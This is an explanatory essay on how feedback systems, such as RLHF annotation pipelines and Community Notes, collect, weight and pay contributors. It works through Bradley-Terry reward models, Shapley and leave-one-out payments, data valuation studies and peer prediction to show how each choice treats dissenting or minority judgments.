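# Rewarding useful contributors and representing minority viewpoints in feedback

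## How contributors' feedback is collected, paid for and combined

A feedback system collects judgments from many people and combines them into one result. These contributors may be paid workers who compare two chatbot answers, or volunteers who rate whether a note under a social media post is helpful. Researchers call them annotators or raters. Some take more care or know more than others, so the system's operator usually keeps a score for each person. The score affects what that person earns, how much their next judgment counts, or whether they can keep taking part.

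Scoring contributors causes problems for minority views. Operators ask for feedback because they don't already have the right answers, so many score contributors by comparing them with one another. Suppose ten contributors read two responses, X and Y, to the same question, and seven prefer X while three prefer Y. The operator has to produce one result and decide how to treat the three people who chose Y.

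### From a judgment to a combined result

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams. They divide the work into four stages: designing the task, recruiting contributors and collecting their answers, checking the quality of the answers, and either repairing the data or settling on a final label for each item. Many of the choices teams make never appear in a published paper, because teams treat them as defaults. For instance, a team that finds poor quality can drop single items or everything a particular contributor produced. Several interviewees believed their items were ambiguous but still needed a single label for each, because the next step in their project required one.

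Companies that build chatbots use this kind of data in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A developer first trains a language model on good example answers. People then compare pairs of the model's responses, and the developer uses their choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives any response a single score. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. In production, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers repeatedly update the preference data and the reward model, so a decision about contributors in one round carries over into the next.

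The standard link between comparisons and scores is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(X \text{ preferred to } Y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_X - r_Y)}}$$

Here $r_X$ and $r_Y$ are the two reward scores, and only the gap between them matters. If the developer keeps all ten votes, the best fit to a seven-to-three split is a gap of $\ln(7/3)$, or about 0.85. Reducing the votes to one label, "X is better", discards the three votes for Y, and the data for this pair then set no upper limit on the gap.

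A chatbot can misrepresent contributors' preferences even if its reward model captures them accurately. In the last step of training, the model's odds of giving answer X over answer Y become its starting odds multiplied by $e^{(r_X - r_Y)/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If the starting odds are even and contributors favor X by 70% to 30%, the trained model matches the vote at $\tau = 1$, picking X 70% of the time. It picks X 84% of the time at $\tau = 0.5$, and at $\tau = 0.1$ it picks Y only about once in 4,800 tries. The main purpose of $\tau$ is to keep training stable, but it also affects how often the 30% minority gets its preferred answer.

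The model also assumes that all ten contributors share one underlying preference and that a vote for Y is a chance departure from it, which matters a good deal for the three. Liu and her co-authors argue that the central statistical problem is deciding what to estimate: an average preference, one for each subgroup, one for each person, or some robust compromise.

Some votes are discarded before they reach the reward model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for practitioners, gives a recipe that uses three annotators per pair, at two to five dollars a comparison, and discards pairs with under 70% agreement. A seven-to-three split would just meet that threshold, but three people can only split three to nothing or two to one. Two to one is 67%, so in practice the rule keeps only unanimous pairs. If three people are drawn at random from the ten, seven of whom prefer X, then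 84 of the 120 possible trios are split and their pair is discarded, 35 are unanimous for X, and one is unanimous for Y. The minority's share therefore falls from 30% of the people to one in 36 of the remaining results, or under 3%.

It is hard to know how common such recipes are. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, point out that the major public preference datasets used one annotator per item or merged several annotators' labels into a consensus. They also cite an analysis showing that after 2022 the developers of major models almost entirely stopped reporting who their annotators were or how those annotators were trained.

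In Community Notes on X (formerly Twitter), users write and rate notes that add context to posts. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) explains that "helpful" ratings must come from a sufficiently diverse set of users, so that partisan leaning does not predict them. Seven favourable ratings out of ten may therefore not be enough if the seven raters usually agree about politics. Meta's *Community Notes* page describes a similar system for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and stresses that contributors, not the company, write and rate the notes.

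### What counts as a good contribution

To score contributors, an operator needs a target to compare each contribution against. The simplest target is a known outcome. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) mix golden questions, which have settled answers, with ordinary ones and pay a bonus to annotators who do well on them. Their analysis implies that golden questions should have highly certain answers and look like the rest of the work. In experiments on the recruitment platform Prolific, they found that these questions revealed annotators' behaviour better than the attention checks common in surveys. A pair of responses that splits people seven to three could never be a golden question, because it has no settled answer. Dissenters therefore lose nothing by preferring the less popular response, but the method measures only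 care on easy items and doesn't measure judgment on contested ones.

A consensus target is based on the contributors' judgments and is usually the majority answer. It is cheap because it requires only several answers to the same item. If seven of ten contributors choose X and three choose Y, and the operator scores them by whether they matched the majority, the seven get 1 and the three get 0. If the operator uses average agreement with the other nine, each of the seven gets 67% (six of nine) and each of the three gets 22% (two of nine). Most of the annotation managers whom Harvey and her co-authors interviewed tried to reach high agreement, though they acknowledged that it does not imply correctness. Contributors can agree because they all misread the instructions in the same way. The managers often felt they needed high agreement anyway for outsiders to accept their data as valid.

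The third option is to aim for the distribution of opinion itself, here 70% for X and 30% for Y. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes research competitions that compare predicted with observed distributions, using measures such as the Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences. A prediction that everybody prefers X is off by 0.3 on each response, which gives a distance of 0.6, while a 70/30 prediction has a distance of 0. Reward models can also aim for the distribution. The one in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) produces a spread of scores for each response. On a dataset with repeated human ratings, its spreads were closer to the human ones than single-score predictions were, and they had several peaks more often where people disagreed more. Even a prediction that exactly matches the ten contributors' opinions is only as representative as that group.

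### Pay, weight and standing

An operator can act on a contributor's score in three independent ways. For example, a platform can pay everyone the same and still give some people's judgments more weight.

Pay is the most direct way to reward contributors. Liu, Wang and colleagues (*How Humans Help LLMs*, 2025) observe that preference comparisons usually have no true label, because different annotators may legitimately prefer different responses. They compare having an expert check an annotator's work with checking whether the annotator's own answers are consistent, and analyse contracts that pay at two levels or in proportion to measured quality. Other schemes pay each person according to their Shapley value, which is the change they make to the combined result, averaged over every order in which people could have joined.

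Platforms also differ in when they pay. According to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, US crowdsourcing platforms pay workers when they submit, while Chinese platforms often pay only after someone has confirmed that the work meets preset standards. *The Making of Performative Accuracy in AI Training* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), based on nine months of fieldwork in China, traces financial and health harms among AI trainers to clients' demands for accuracy. As Harvey and her co-authors summarise that study, managers often treated all work with low agreement between annotators as error and refused to pay large numbers of them, although disagreement on that scale is more likely a sign of an unclear or impossible task.

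*Weight* is how much a person's judgment counts in the combined result. One common method adds a reliability parameter for each annotator to the Bradley-Terry model. The parameter is high for people whose choices closely follow the shared ranking and low for people who often depart from it, so the later comparisons of those who depart from it change the estimate less. In a plain weighted vote where seven people choose X and three choose Y, halving the weight of the three raises X's share from 70% to 82%.

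*Standing* is the right to go on taking part. *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (2021) reports that 19% of tasks on the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk were open only to workers with enough approved work, and that those tasks paid a median of $4.14 an hour, compared with $2.54 overall. On Community Notes, standing depends on a score called Rating Impact. Twitter announced that new contributors would start at zero and could write notes once they reached five. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) reports that the score rises when a contributor's rating matches a note's eventual status and falls when it does not. Losing standing has a greater effect than a lower weight when it removes contributors altogether. If two of the three who chose Y drop out, the next vote will be seven to one, and the operator may never notice that anything is missing.

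### Why a contributor dissents

Somebody may choose Y by mistake, because they misread the question or were tired. They may know something the other two do not. For example, a nurse may notice that X recommends a dose of medicine that is unsafe for children. Or they may want something different from a response, such as bluntness when the majority prefers tact. Better training helps with mistakes. The nurse's vote should probably count for more than the others. Neither training nor evidence will settle a difference in values.

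Disagreement among contributors can come from error, differences in information or differences in values, and real disagreement includes all three. Xu and her co-authors cite a study of two preference datasets in which over 30% of examples showed disagreement, and pure annotation error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, note that a label far from the average may come from a member of an affected community who understands the example better than the other contributors, in which case the average label reflects prejudice. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that mental health experts, despite their expertise, disagreed about AI responses for normative reasons because they were working from different professional frameworks.

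Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, sort disagreement among annotators into failures to carry out the task, ambiguous policy wording and differing values. They concede that the last two overlap, since clarifying a vague rule often means choosing whose understanding of it to adopt.

An agreement score cannot distinguish between the careless reader, the nurse and the person who likes bluntness, who all get 22%. A contributor who clicks on the likely favourite without reading gets 67%. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested how much this matters on two datasets in which other quality checks had identified the spammers (19 of 123 annotators in one and 40 of 207 in the other). They ranked annotators by three common reliability measures and removed the lowest scorers. Once they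 had removed more than about 5% of annotators, every method moved the average answer further from that of the genuine annotators. Most spammers looked statistically like everyone else, and those who stood out tended to give the same answer repeatedly, whereas the filters are mostly designed to catch random clicking. The test covers only two datasets because the researchers found the other 20 they considered unusable.

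More information about each contributor would help. Asking the same person again some weeks later can show whether an answer was a settled view or a slip, but Harvey and her co-authors cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers reported doing this. Asking again would not distinguish the nurse from the person who likes bluntness, since both would choose Y again.

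### Presence, expression and influence

"Pluralism" can mean many things. For a feedback system it is useful to break it into three that an operator could measure.

*Presence* is who takes part, and simple counts can measure much of it. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that the most active 1% of raters on Community Notes supply 23.1% of all ratings and the top 10% supply 61.5%. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) reports that 20% of raters supply 80% of ratings. A viewpoint common among users can be rare among the people who do most of the rating.

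*Expression* is whether reports match private views, which is much harder to observe. If one of the three expects X to win and votes for it to protect their score, the recorded vote is eight to two. Most operators would read this increase in agreement as better quality. Detecting the change requires a comparison, such as between what people report when a reward depends on their answer and what they report when nothing depends on it.

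A report has *influence* if it changes the result. Under majority rule, X wins with or without the three. If the result is an average, their votes move it from 100% to 70%. Influence on a trained model is harder to measure. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found that, on posts where annotators disagreed about hate speech, three models sided with the majority about 70% of the time. That is close to the rate for a system that copies one annotator at random, because with three annotators per post a typical split is two to one, and such a system would side with the majority 67% of the time. A better measure might be what Xu and her co-authors call minority regret, which is how much worse off a minority is than it would be with a model fitted to its own preferences.

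The three contributors who chose Y took part and, we assume, answered honestly. If they misread the question, cutting their pay, weight or standing improves the result. If they knew something the others didn't, it discards the most useful answers. If they hold different values, it treats their preferences as less important. But a rule that leaves their pay, weight and standing intact does the same for careless contributors. The operator has to choose a rule without knowing which case applies, and then apply it to many thousands of pairs.

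## Paying contributors for their marginal contribution to a shared target

An operator who can't tell why people dissent could still pay them for their effect on the result. A contributor's *marginal contribution* is how much the result's score changes when that person joins the group. Suppose a reward model trained on nine people's comparisons scores 78% on a test, and adding a tenth person's comparisons raises the score to 80%. The tenth person's marginal contribution to that group is two percentage points.

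A person's marginal contribution depends on who has already joined. If eight people in a row choose response X, the first decides the result and the eighth doesn't change it, even if both read the responses equally carefully. Paying people for what they changed on arrival would mostly reward them for being early.

### The Shapley value and its relatives

The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, solves this by averaging over every order in which people could have joined. Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues (2022), in *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*, write contributor $i$'s value as

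$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \left[ U(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - U(P_i^{\pi}) \right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of contributors, $\pi$ runs through all the orders in which they could join, and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of contributors who joined before $i$ in that order. The *utility function* $U$ scores the result produced by any subset of contributors. For a reward model, $U$ combines a procedure that trains a model on the subset's comparisons with a measure that scores the model.

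Ten contributors can join in 3,628,800 orders, which involve 1,024 different subsets. If every subset needs its own trained model, the exact calculation requires far too much computation, so researchers usually average over a random sample of orders.

*Leave-one-out value* takes much less computation. It compares the full group's value with its value without person $i$, $U(N) - U(N \setminus \{i\})$, and ignores every smaller group.

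Both measures belong to a family called *semivalues*, which are weighted averages of marginal contributions. The appendix to Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, gives the general form:

$$\psi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} w_{|S|} \left[ U(S \cup \{i\}) - U(S) \right]$$

The weight $w_{|S|}$ depends only on how many people are in the subset $S$, and the weights add up to 1 across all the subsets. The Shapley value uses $w_k = 1/\left(n\binom{n-1}{k}\right)$, which gives every subset size the same total weight. Leave-one-out puts all the weight on the subset containing everyone else. A third option, the Banzhaf value, comes from the study of weighted voting and gives every subset the same weight, $1/2^{n-1}$. Most subsets are medium-sized, so very small and very large ones get little of the total weight.

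### The case for paying by Shapley value

The main argument for the Shapley value is that it's the only single-valued rule with four properties that people might reasonably want from a payment scheme. Someone who never changes any group's score gets nothing. Two people who would change every group's score by the same amount get the same payment. The payments add up to the whole improvement over having no data. And if the operator adds two utility functions together, each person's payments add up too, so they get the same total whether the operator pays for helpfulness and safety separately or together. Rozemberczki et al. call these the null player, symmetry, efficiency and linearity properties, and state the uniqueness result as Shapley's theorem.

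Leave-one-out lacks the efficiency property, which can matter a good deal when contributors duplicate one another's work. Suppose two nurses each report that a response recommends an unsafe dose, and either report would be enough to get it withdrawn. Leave-one-out pays both nurses nothing, because removing either report wouldn't change the outcome. The Shapley value pays each of them half the value of the withdrawal.

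Flat payment gives a person who clicks at random as much as a person who reads everything, which leaves the operator less money for the careful reader. A Shapley payment depends on how the score changes with and without each person's contribution. Anyone can in principle check this, and the operator doesn't have to judge anybody's motives, qualifications or identity. If some contributors improve the result more than others, it seems fair to pay them more.

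However, all four properties constrain how payments are calculated from the utility function, not the utility function itself. Symmetry guarantees that two people who choose X for the same pair get equal pay, but it doesn't determine how their pay should compare with that of somebody who chooses Y. Diehl and Wilson argue that, for fairness in general, the properties acquire practical legitimacy only if the people affected agree on how to define and score the alternative outcomes.

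### Three contributors and two targets

A small example shows how much depends on this. A and B prefer response X, and C prefers response Y.

The first target is the majority answer. A subset scores 1 if its majority chooses X, 0.5 if there is a tie or no data, and 0 if its majority chooses Y. The second target is the spread of opinion among all three people, 2/3 of whom choose X. A subset scores 1 minus the distance between its share for X and 2/3. If a subset has no data, its share counts as 1/2.

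| Subset | Score, majority target | Score, distribution target |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| A alone, or B alone | 1 | 2/3 |
| C alone | 0 | 1/3 |
| A and B | 1 | 2/3 |
| A and C, or B and C | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

C's Shapley value under the majority target is the average change in score when C joins, taken over the six orders in which A, B and C can arrive. In two orders C comes first and lowers the score from 1/2 to 0. In another two C comes second, after A or B, and turns a win for X into a tie, which also lowers the score by 1/2. In the remaining two C comes last and changes nothing. Four losses of 1/2 over six orders average −1/3. The same calculation gives A and B 5/12 each, and the three values add up to 1/2, the improvement from having no data to having data from all three.

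Under the distribution target, C still lowers the score by coming first, from 5/6 to 1/3, because C alone has a share of 0 for X. That is a loss of 1/2. But coming second now raises the score by 1/6, since a tie is closer to 2/3 than unanimity is, and coming last raises it by 1/3. These three cases are equally common, so the changes average to 0, which is C's Shapley value. A and B get 1/12 each.

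Leave-one-out gives different payments again. Under the majority target, removing A or B produces a tie and removing C still leaves X, so A and B get 1/2 each and C gets 0. Under the distribution target, removing A or B lowers the value by 1/6 and removing C lowers it by 1/3, so C is paid twice as much as each of the others.

C did exactly the same thing in all four calculations. Depending on the operator's choices, C owes money, earns nothing or earns the most.

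When the target is the majority's answer, X, C can't earn anything under any semivalue, even if X is wrong and C knows it. Adding a vote for Y can never move a group's majority towards X, so each of C's marginal contributions is zero or negative, and so is any weighted average of them. C's Banzhaf value, for instance, is −3/8. If the target were instead a known outcome in favour of Y, the signs would reverse and C would receive 1/3.

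Similarly, under the majority target, leave-one-out pays nothing to any of the ten contributors who split seven to three over X and Y, because X wins whichever one of them is missing. The Shapley value rewards each of the seven with about 0.138 and penalizes each of the three slightly more, with about −0.156.

Leave-one-out with the distribution target has the opposite tendency. If a share $p$ of the group chooses X, each of them earns $(1-p)/(n-1)$ and each person who chooses Y earns $p/(n-1)$. For the ten, each of the seven earns 0.033 and each of the three earns 0.078. The two sides earn the same total however lopsided the group is, so a single dissenter in a group of ten earns as much as the other nine combined.

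This might appeal to somebody who wants to protect minority views, but it rewards mistakes just as much, as long as they are rare.

### What the formula leaves open

After choosing a target, an operator still has decisions to make, some of which look like technicalities. For example, one person's answer may not count as a measurement of the spread of opinion. Suppose the operator therefore scores every single-person subset at 5/6, the same as having no data, and leaves the scores for groups of two or three unchanged.

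C no longer loses anything by coming first, and coming second has no effect either, because the pair's score of 5/6 is the same as the single person's. Only the gain of 1/3 from coming last remains, so C's Shapley value rises from 0 to 1/9. A's and B's each fall from 1/12 to 1/36, so C now earns four times as much as either of them.

The operator could instead keep the original rule for single people but square the distances, as statisticians often do. Squaring doesn't change the ranking of the subsets, but C's Shapley value drops to −2/27, and A and B get 11/216 each.

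These fractions are easier to compare as money. The table scales each set of values so that the operator spends $6 in total.

| Utility function | Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answer | Shapley | $5 | $5 | −$4 |
| Majority answer | Leave-one-out | $3 | $3 | $0 |
| Distribution | Shapley | $3 | $3 | $0 |
| Distribution | Leave-one-out | $1.50 | $1.50 | $3 |
| Distribution, single people scored as no data | Shapley | $1 | $1 | $4 |
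| Distribution, squared distances | Shapley | $11 | $11 | −$16 |

Few operators could charge C $16. If they paid C nothing and kept A's and B's payments the same, they would overspend. If they cut those payments to fit the budget, they would lose the efficiency property, which was one reason for using the Shapley value.

Diehl and Wilson study this problem in real datasets. They point out that a machine-learning task normally specifies only the model trained on all the data, while the Shapley value also requires a result for every smaller subset, which nobody has had to define. In their example, an analyst fits a standard regression with 100 variables to 1,000 records. With fewer than 100 records, the method has no unique solution. The analyst could defensibly switch to another method for those subsets or declare them worthless and score them like an empty set. One widely used software package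 for valuing data ignores subsets of fewer than five records by default.

They group such options into "ambiguity sets", which are sets of utility functions that are equally defensible for the same task. One set contains functions that differ only in how they treat small subsets, like the rule about single people above. Another contains functions that rank all models in the same order but space the scores differently, such as plain and squared distance. The third contains functions that weigh types of error differently. For example, a medical test can raise a false alarm or miss a disease, and people seldom agree on exactly how much worse one is than the other.

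They tested how far values could move on five prediction tasks, scaling the payouts to average one unit and comparing each data point's best and worst outcome within a set. In their credit data, the median person's payout differed by about five times the average payout between the most and least favourable treatment of small subsets, and some people's differed by as much as 15 times the average. C's move from $0 to $4 in the table is a difference of twice the average payout.

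The five-unit figure is the gap between two extremes picked separately for each person, so it doesn't measure how much a typical person would lose if the operator changed one setting. The researchers also tried random groups containing a tenth of the data. The groups' combined payouts shifted too, so members' gains and losses didn't fully cancel out.

The choice of utility function affected removal less than pay. Developers sometimes use these values to discard the lowest-ranked tenth of their data, and between 2% and 5% of points crossed that cutoff depending on the utility function. That is a small share of all the data, but only a tenth of the points fall below the cutoff, so the choice matters quite a lot to anyone whose data is near it.

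The choice of semivalue can help with part of this. The Banzhaf value puts less weight on small groups, and its rankings barely changed when the treatment of small groups did, though they were about as unstable as Shapley rankings under the other two kinds of change. Leave-one-out ignores groups smaller than $n-1$, so it avoids the first problem in the example, and C's $3 stays the same whether or not single people count as data. Rescaling the scores doesn't change its ranking either. But it handles duplicated work badly, as with the two nurses.

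An operator could also exploit the ambiguity. Since a Shapley value is a sum of average contributions at each group size, an operator can calculate those averages once, then try many rules for small groups with almost no extra computation and keep the one that favours a preferred set of people. Diehl and Wilson prove that this is feasible for several kinds of ambiguity set. Even an operator acting in good faith would have no basis in the theory for picking a rule. Publishing the formula wouldn't be enough in either case. The utility function would have to be chosen before anybody saw the payouts, preferably not by the operator alone.

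The choice of performance measure can change which data points look valuable. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-Based Data Valuation*, ranked the points in eight public datasets by Shapley value, once using accuracy as the measure and once using the F1 score, which focuses on how well a model identifies one of the two classes. The correlation between the two rankings, which runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order, was 0.95 for a breast cancer dataset and 0.81 for another, but −0.19 for data on Titanic passengers and −0.47 for credit data. In those last two, points that ranked high under one measure tended to rank low under the other.

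With the Banzhaf value, the rankings agreed better in seven of the eight datasets and worse in the eighth (0.40 instead of 0.67). The authors conclude that some datasets can't support a meaningful ranking and that practitioners should test for this first. Their method for testing relies on linearity. If an operator gives helpfulness a weight of $\nu$ and harmlessness a weight of $1-\nu$, each person's value is the average of their values for the two goals, weighted in the same way. The operator can calculate those two values once and then see how the ranking changes as $\nu$ varies.

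The same shortcut works for A, B and C. An operator who gave the majority and distribution targets equal weight would value C at −1/6, halfway between −1/3 and 0.

### Valuing whole sources of preference data

A contributor usually supplies many comparisons, and a company may buy them in bulk from several suppliers. The operator then has to decide whether to value each comparison, each person or each supplier.

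Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, show that dividing the same data among suppliers differently can change the payments. If an operator treats each supplier as a single player, a supplier can often earn more by splitting itself into several, which they call a shell company attack. They prove that the attack increases the supplier's total payment on average when all the data come from the same population and the benefit of extra data levels off in a particular way. They propose calculating a value for every data point and paying each supplier the sum of its points' values. They prove that this is the only method that satisfies group versions of Shapley's properties and under which a supplier's payment doesn't depend on how the other suppliers are organised.

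Their theorem doesn't cover groups that hold different opinions, and in the three-person example, counting A and B as one player can raise or lower their combined value. Under the majority target, it lowers their total from 5/6 to 3/4 and raises C's value from −1/3 to −1/4. Under the distribution target, it raises their total from 1/6 to 1/4 and lowers C's value from 0 to −1/12. A dissenter's value therefore depends partly on who counts as a separate contributor.

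The most direct application to chatbots is *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, by Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025). They wanted Shapley values for nine sources of preference data. The obvious method would train a separate language model on each of the 511 non-empty subsets of those sources, but they needed only nine training runs, one for each source.

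The saving comes from a property of training methods that adjust a language model directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model. Such training raises or lowers the log-probability of each possible response relative to the starting model. If training worked perfectly and went through the sources one after another, each source would add its own adjustment, and the order wouldn't matter. The score that a subset $S$ of sources would give to response $y$ is then

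$$\hat{s}_S(y) = \log \pi_0(y) + \sum_{i \in S} \left[ \log \pi_i(y) - \log \pi_0(y) \right]$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting model's probability of giving $y$ and $\pi_i(y)$ is the probability after training on source $i$ alone. Adding a few numbers replaces a whole training run.

Real training isn't perfect, so the researchers checked the shortcut on four small language models. They trained some of the combinations in full and compared the results with the reconstructed scores. The errors were at most twice the differences from repeating the same training with a different random seed.

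To value the sources, they generated 16 candidate responses to each test prompt, used the formula to find the one each subset of sources would choose, and scored the choices with three existing reward models. The values were broadly consistent across the reward models. Sources with a high value under one usually had some value under the others, and several sources were close to zero under all three. Two collections of chatbot conversations, ShareGPT and UltraChat, differed from the rest mainly under the third reward model.

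This is more reassuring than the credit data, but it doesn't test what happens to minority opinion. The nine sources all come from one dataset, UltraFeedback, which the researchers divided by where the prompts came from. One source contains questions that tempt people into common misconceptions, for example, and four come from a collection of instruction tasks. In every source, the preferred response is the one with the highest score in the dataset and the rejected response is the one with the lowest. The sources therefore differ in their prompts, but they weren't divided by who preferred what, and none was set up with Y as the preferred response where another had X.

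Agreement among the three reward models can't fill this gap. If all three give higher scores to responses that most people like, they will all assign a low value to a source of unpopular preferences, just as any two versions of the majority target would to C. A proper test would give the same prompts to groups of people known to disagree, treat each group as a source, and score the results against each group's own preferences as well as against the average.

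Such a test could have surprising results because, in the formula's idealised case, a source's adjustment depends on the pattern of preferences in it, not on how many people or comparisons it contains. If three people who prefer Y formed one source and seven people who prefer X with equal consistency formed another, the two groups would pull the model equally hard. If the operator split the seven into two sources, their preference would count twice.

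### What valuation studies found about demographic groups

The closest available evidence on minorities is indirect and comes from studies of how data valuation treats demographic groups. The data are mostly records about people, such as loan applicants, so a low value means that a person's record did little for a model's accuracy, not that the person expressed an unpopular view.

In *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards*, Naggita and LaChance (2025) applied six valuation methods to nine datasets. They deleted some entries, filled the gaps using 12 standard techniques, and looked at which records each method would discard. Changing the gap-filling technique alone substantially changed the rankings.

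The clearest result is that discarding the 20% of records with the lowest Shapley values made the less common outcomes even rarer in all or nearly all of the nine datasets. Results with leave-one-out varied much more. In a set of climate simulations, of which 91.3% ran successfully, the failures received lower values than the successes. A plausible explanation is that overall accuracy depends mostly on common cases, so a record that helps with rare ones does little to improve it. A variant of the Shapley value that separates a record's effect on its own class from its effect on others largely removed the difference. Rare outcomes are more like minority answers than demographic groups are, because a rare outcome is defined by its label.

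The results for demographic groups were mixed. In a German dataset on credit risk, discarding low-valued records worsened the balance between women and men, whichever technique was used to fill in missing values. In data on liver patients in India, selecting records with the same approximation of the Shapley value improved the balance between age groups, again with every technique. In a survey about contraception, women with many children, who were rare in the data, often received lower values. Overall, discarding data by value usually did not make the resulting models fairer across sexes or age groups, but under-represented people did not consistently receive lower values.

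Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver (2023) also studied the German credit data, in *Towards Algorithmic Fairness by means of Instance-level Data Re-weighting based on Shapley*, and found that values based on accuracy were distributed similarly for women and men. Records of people with good credit had higher values than records of people with bad credit, regardless of sex. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because they used different approximations of the Shapley value and prepared the data differently. But an operator relying on either one alone would have drawn the wrong general lesson.

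Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver then changed the utility function. Their method, FairShap, measures how much each record contributes to equal treatment of two groups and gives helpful records more weight in training. They measured the gap between the groups in how often the model correctly identified people with the positive outcome, such as good credit or a high income. The table gives their averages over 50 random splits of each dataset, with gaps in percentage points. The Adult dataset covers incomes, and COMPAS covers reoffending.

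| Dataset and groups | Gap, no weighting | Gap, weighted by accuracy value | Gap, weighted by fairness value | Accuracy, no weighting → fairness weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, sex | 10.7 | 9.7 | 0.2 | 69.7% → 68.6% |
| German credit, age | 22.4 | 19.3 | 1.9 | 70.4% → 68.1% |
| Adult, sex | 45.1 | 45.2 | 0.1 | 80.3% → 79.0% |
| Adult, race | 16.4 | 16.1 | 0.7 | 80.3% → 80.2% |
| COMPAS, sex | 15.8 | 15.6 | 1.9 | 66.6% → 66.3% |
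| COMPAS, race | 18.4 | 18.4 | 3.6 | 66.3% → 64.8% |

Weighting by accuracy value hardly changed the gaps. Weighting by fairness value closed most of them, usually lowering accuracy by a point or two. The loss was larger in the German data by age, where a measure that gives both outcomes equal importance fell from 0.52 to 0.35. Both weightings used the same Shapley formula and differed only in the utility function, as with C under the two targets.

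Individual values weren't always necessary, either. A much older method gives the same weight to everyone who shares a group and an outcome. It reduced the gap between women and men in the Adult data to 0.2 points and matched FairShap's accuracy. It did slightly better than FairShap on race in COMPAS, but considerably worse on the German data.

Naggita and LaChance conclude that simple uses of these values are unsuitable for setting fair pay. Besides the instability, they object that contributors must hand over their data before learning what it is worth, while the buyer controls the settings that determine the price. They propose that buyers publish a standard record of how they calculated any values, and suggest that it may often be easier to pay people fairly and consistently by fixing prices in advance, independently of any model's performance. Fixed prices would remove the incentive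 for careful work that made paying for marginal contributions attractive, so an operator would need another way to deal with people who click at random.

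## Paying contributors for agreeing with one another

Golden questions don't work for a pair of responses that divides people, but an operator can still compare a contributor's answer with other contributors' answers. Paying people based on this comparison is called *peer prediction*. Its simplest form is *output agreement*, in which the operator matches two contributors at random and pays both if their answers are the same. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Users* (Agarwal, Mandal and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the ESP game, in which two strangers look at the same image online and both score when they type the same label.

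Output agreement saves the operator the work of checking every answer and the expense of golden questions. Dasgupta and Ghosh point out in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* that checking every answer would take as much work as doing the tasks oneself. Golden questions cost money because the operator pays for answers it already has, and Goel and Faltings (2019) note in *Deep Bayesian Trust* that they can leak among workers when operators reuse them. Paying for agreement still catches some carelessness, since a person who clicks at random between two responses matches a peer only half the time.

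### Why an unpopular answer costs money

Suppose every pair in a batch has a tactful response, X, and a blunt one, Y. On a quarter of the pairs, 60% of contributors prefer Y, and on the rest 20% do, so contributors prefer Y 30% of the time overall. They know these figures but can't tell which kind of pair they are looking at.

Someone who prefers Y on a particular pair has evidence that the pair is of the first kind, where that preference is more common. The probability that it is of the first kind rises from 25% to 0.25 × 0.6 / 0.3, or 50%. They should therefore expect a random peer to prefer Y with probability 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 40%.

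That is higher than 0.3 but still under half. If a match pays 1 and everyone else is honest, someone who prefers Y expects to earn 0.4 for reporting Y and 0.6 for reporting X. Someone who prefers X expects 0.74 for reporting X and 0.26 for reporting Y, so only people who prefer Y have a reason to misreport.

If they all do, every recorded answer is X, even on the pairs where 60% of people prefer Y. The rule can therefore hide a majority view as well as a minority one, while the operator sees perfect agreement. No one gains by being the only contributor to go back to answering honestly, because their Y answers would never match anyone else's. Game theorists call a stable pattern like this an *equilibrium*. Contributors also earn more this way than they would if everyone were honest, because they all collect the full payment on every pair, whereas honest contributors match only 64% of the time.

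Some versions add a fine for disagreeing. Witkowski, Bachrach and colleagues show in *Dwelling on the Negative* that well-chosen fines can keep low-quality contributors away while better ones still take part and make an effort. Their model assumes that two objects have a true ranking, and a contributor's quality is their chance of finding it. On a matter of taste, the same fines would drive out dissenters. With a payment of 1 for a match and a fine of 1 for a mismatch, an honest person who prefers Y loses 0.2 per pair on average and would do better to leave, while one who prefers X gains 0.49.

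### Rejected work and suppressed judgments

Paid annotators rarely face this exact rule. More often, the client, called the requester on crowdwork platforms, accepts or rejects their finished work. *Whose Ground Truth?* cites a 2015 study in which 94% of crowdworkers had had work rejected or gone unpaid. In *A Survey of NLP-Related Crowdsourcing HITs* (2021), however, workers had recorded rejections from only 10 of 72 requesters, and four of those 10 had rejection rates above 25%.

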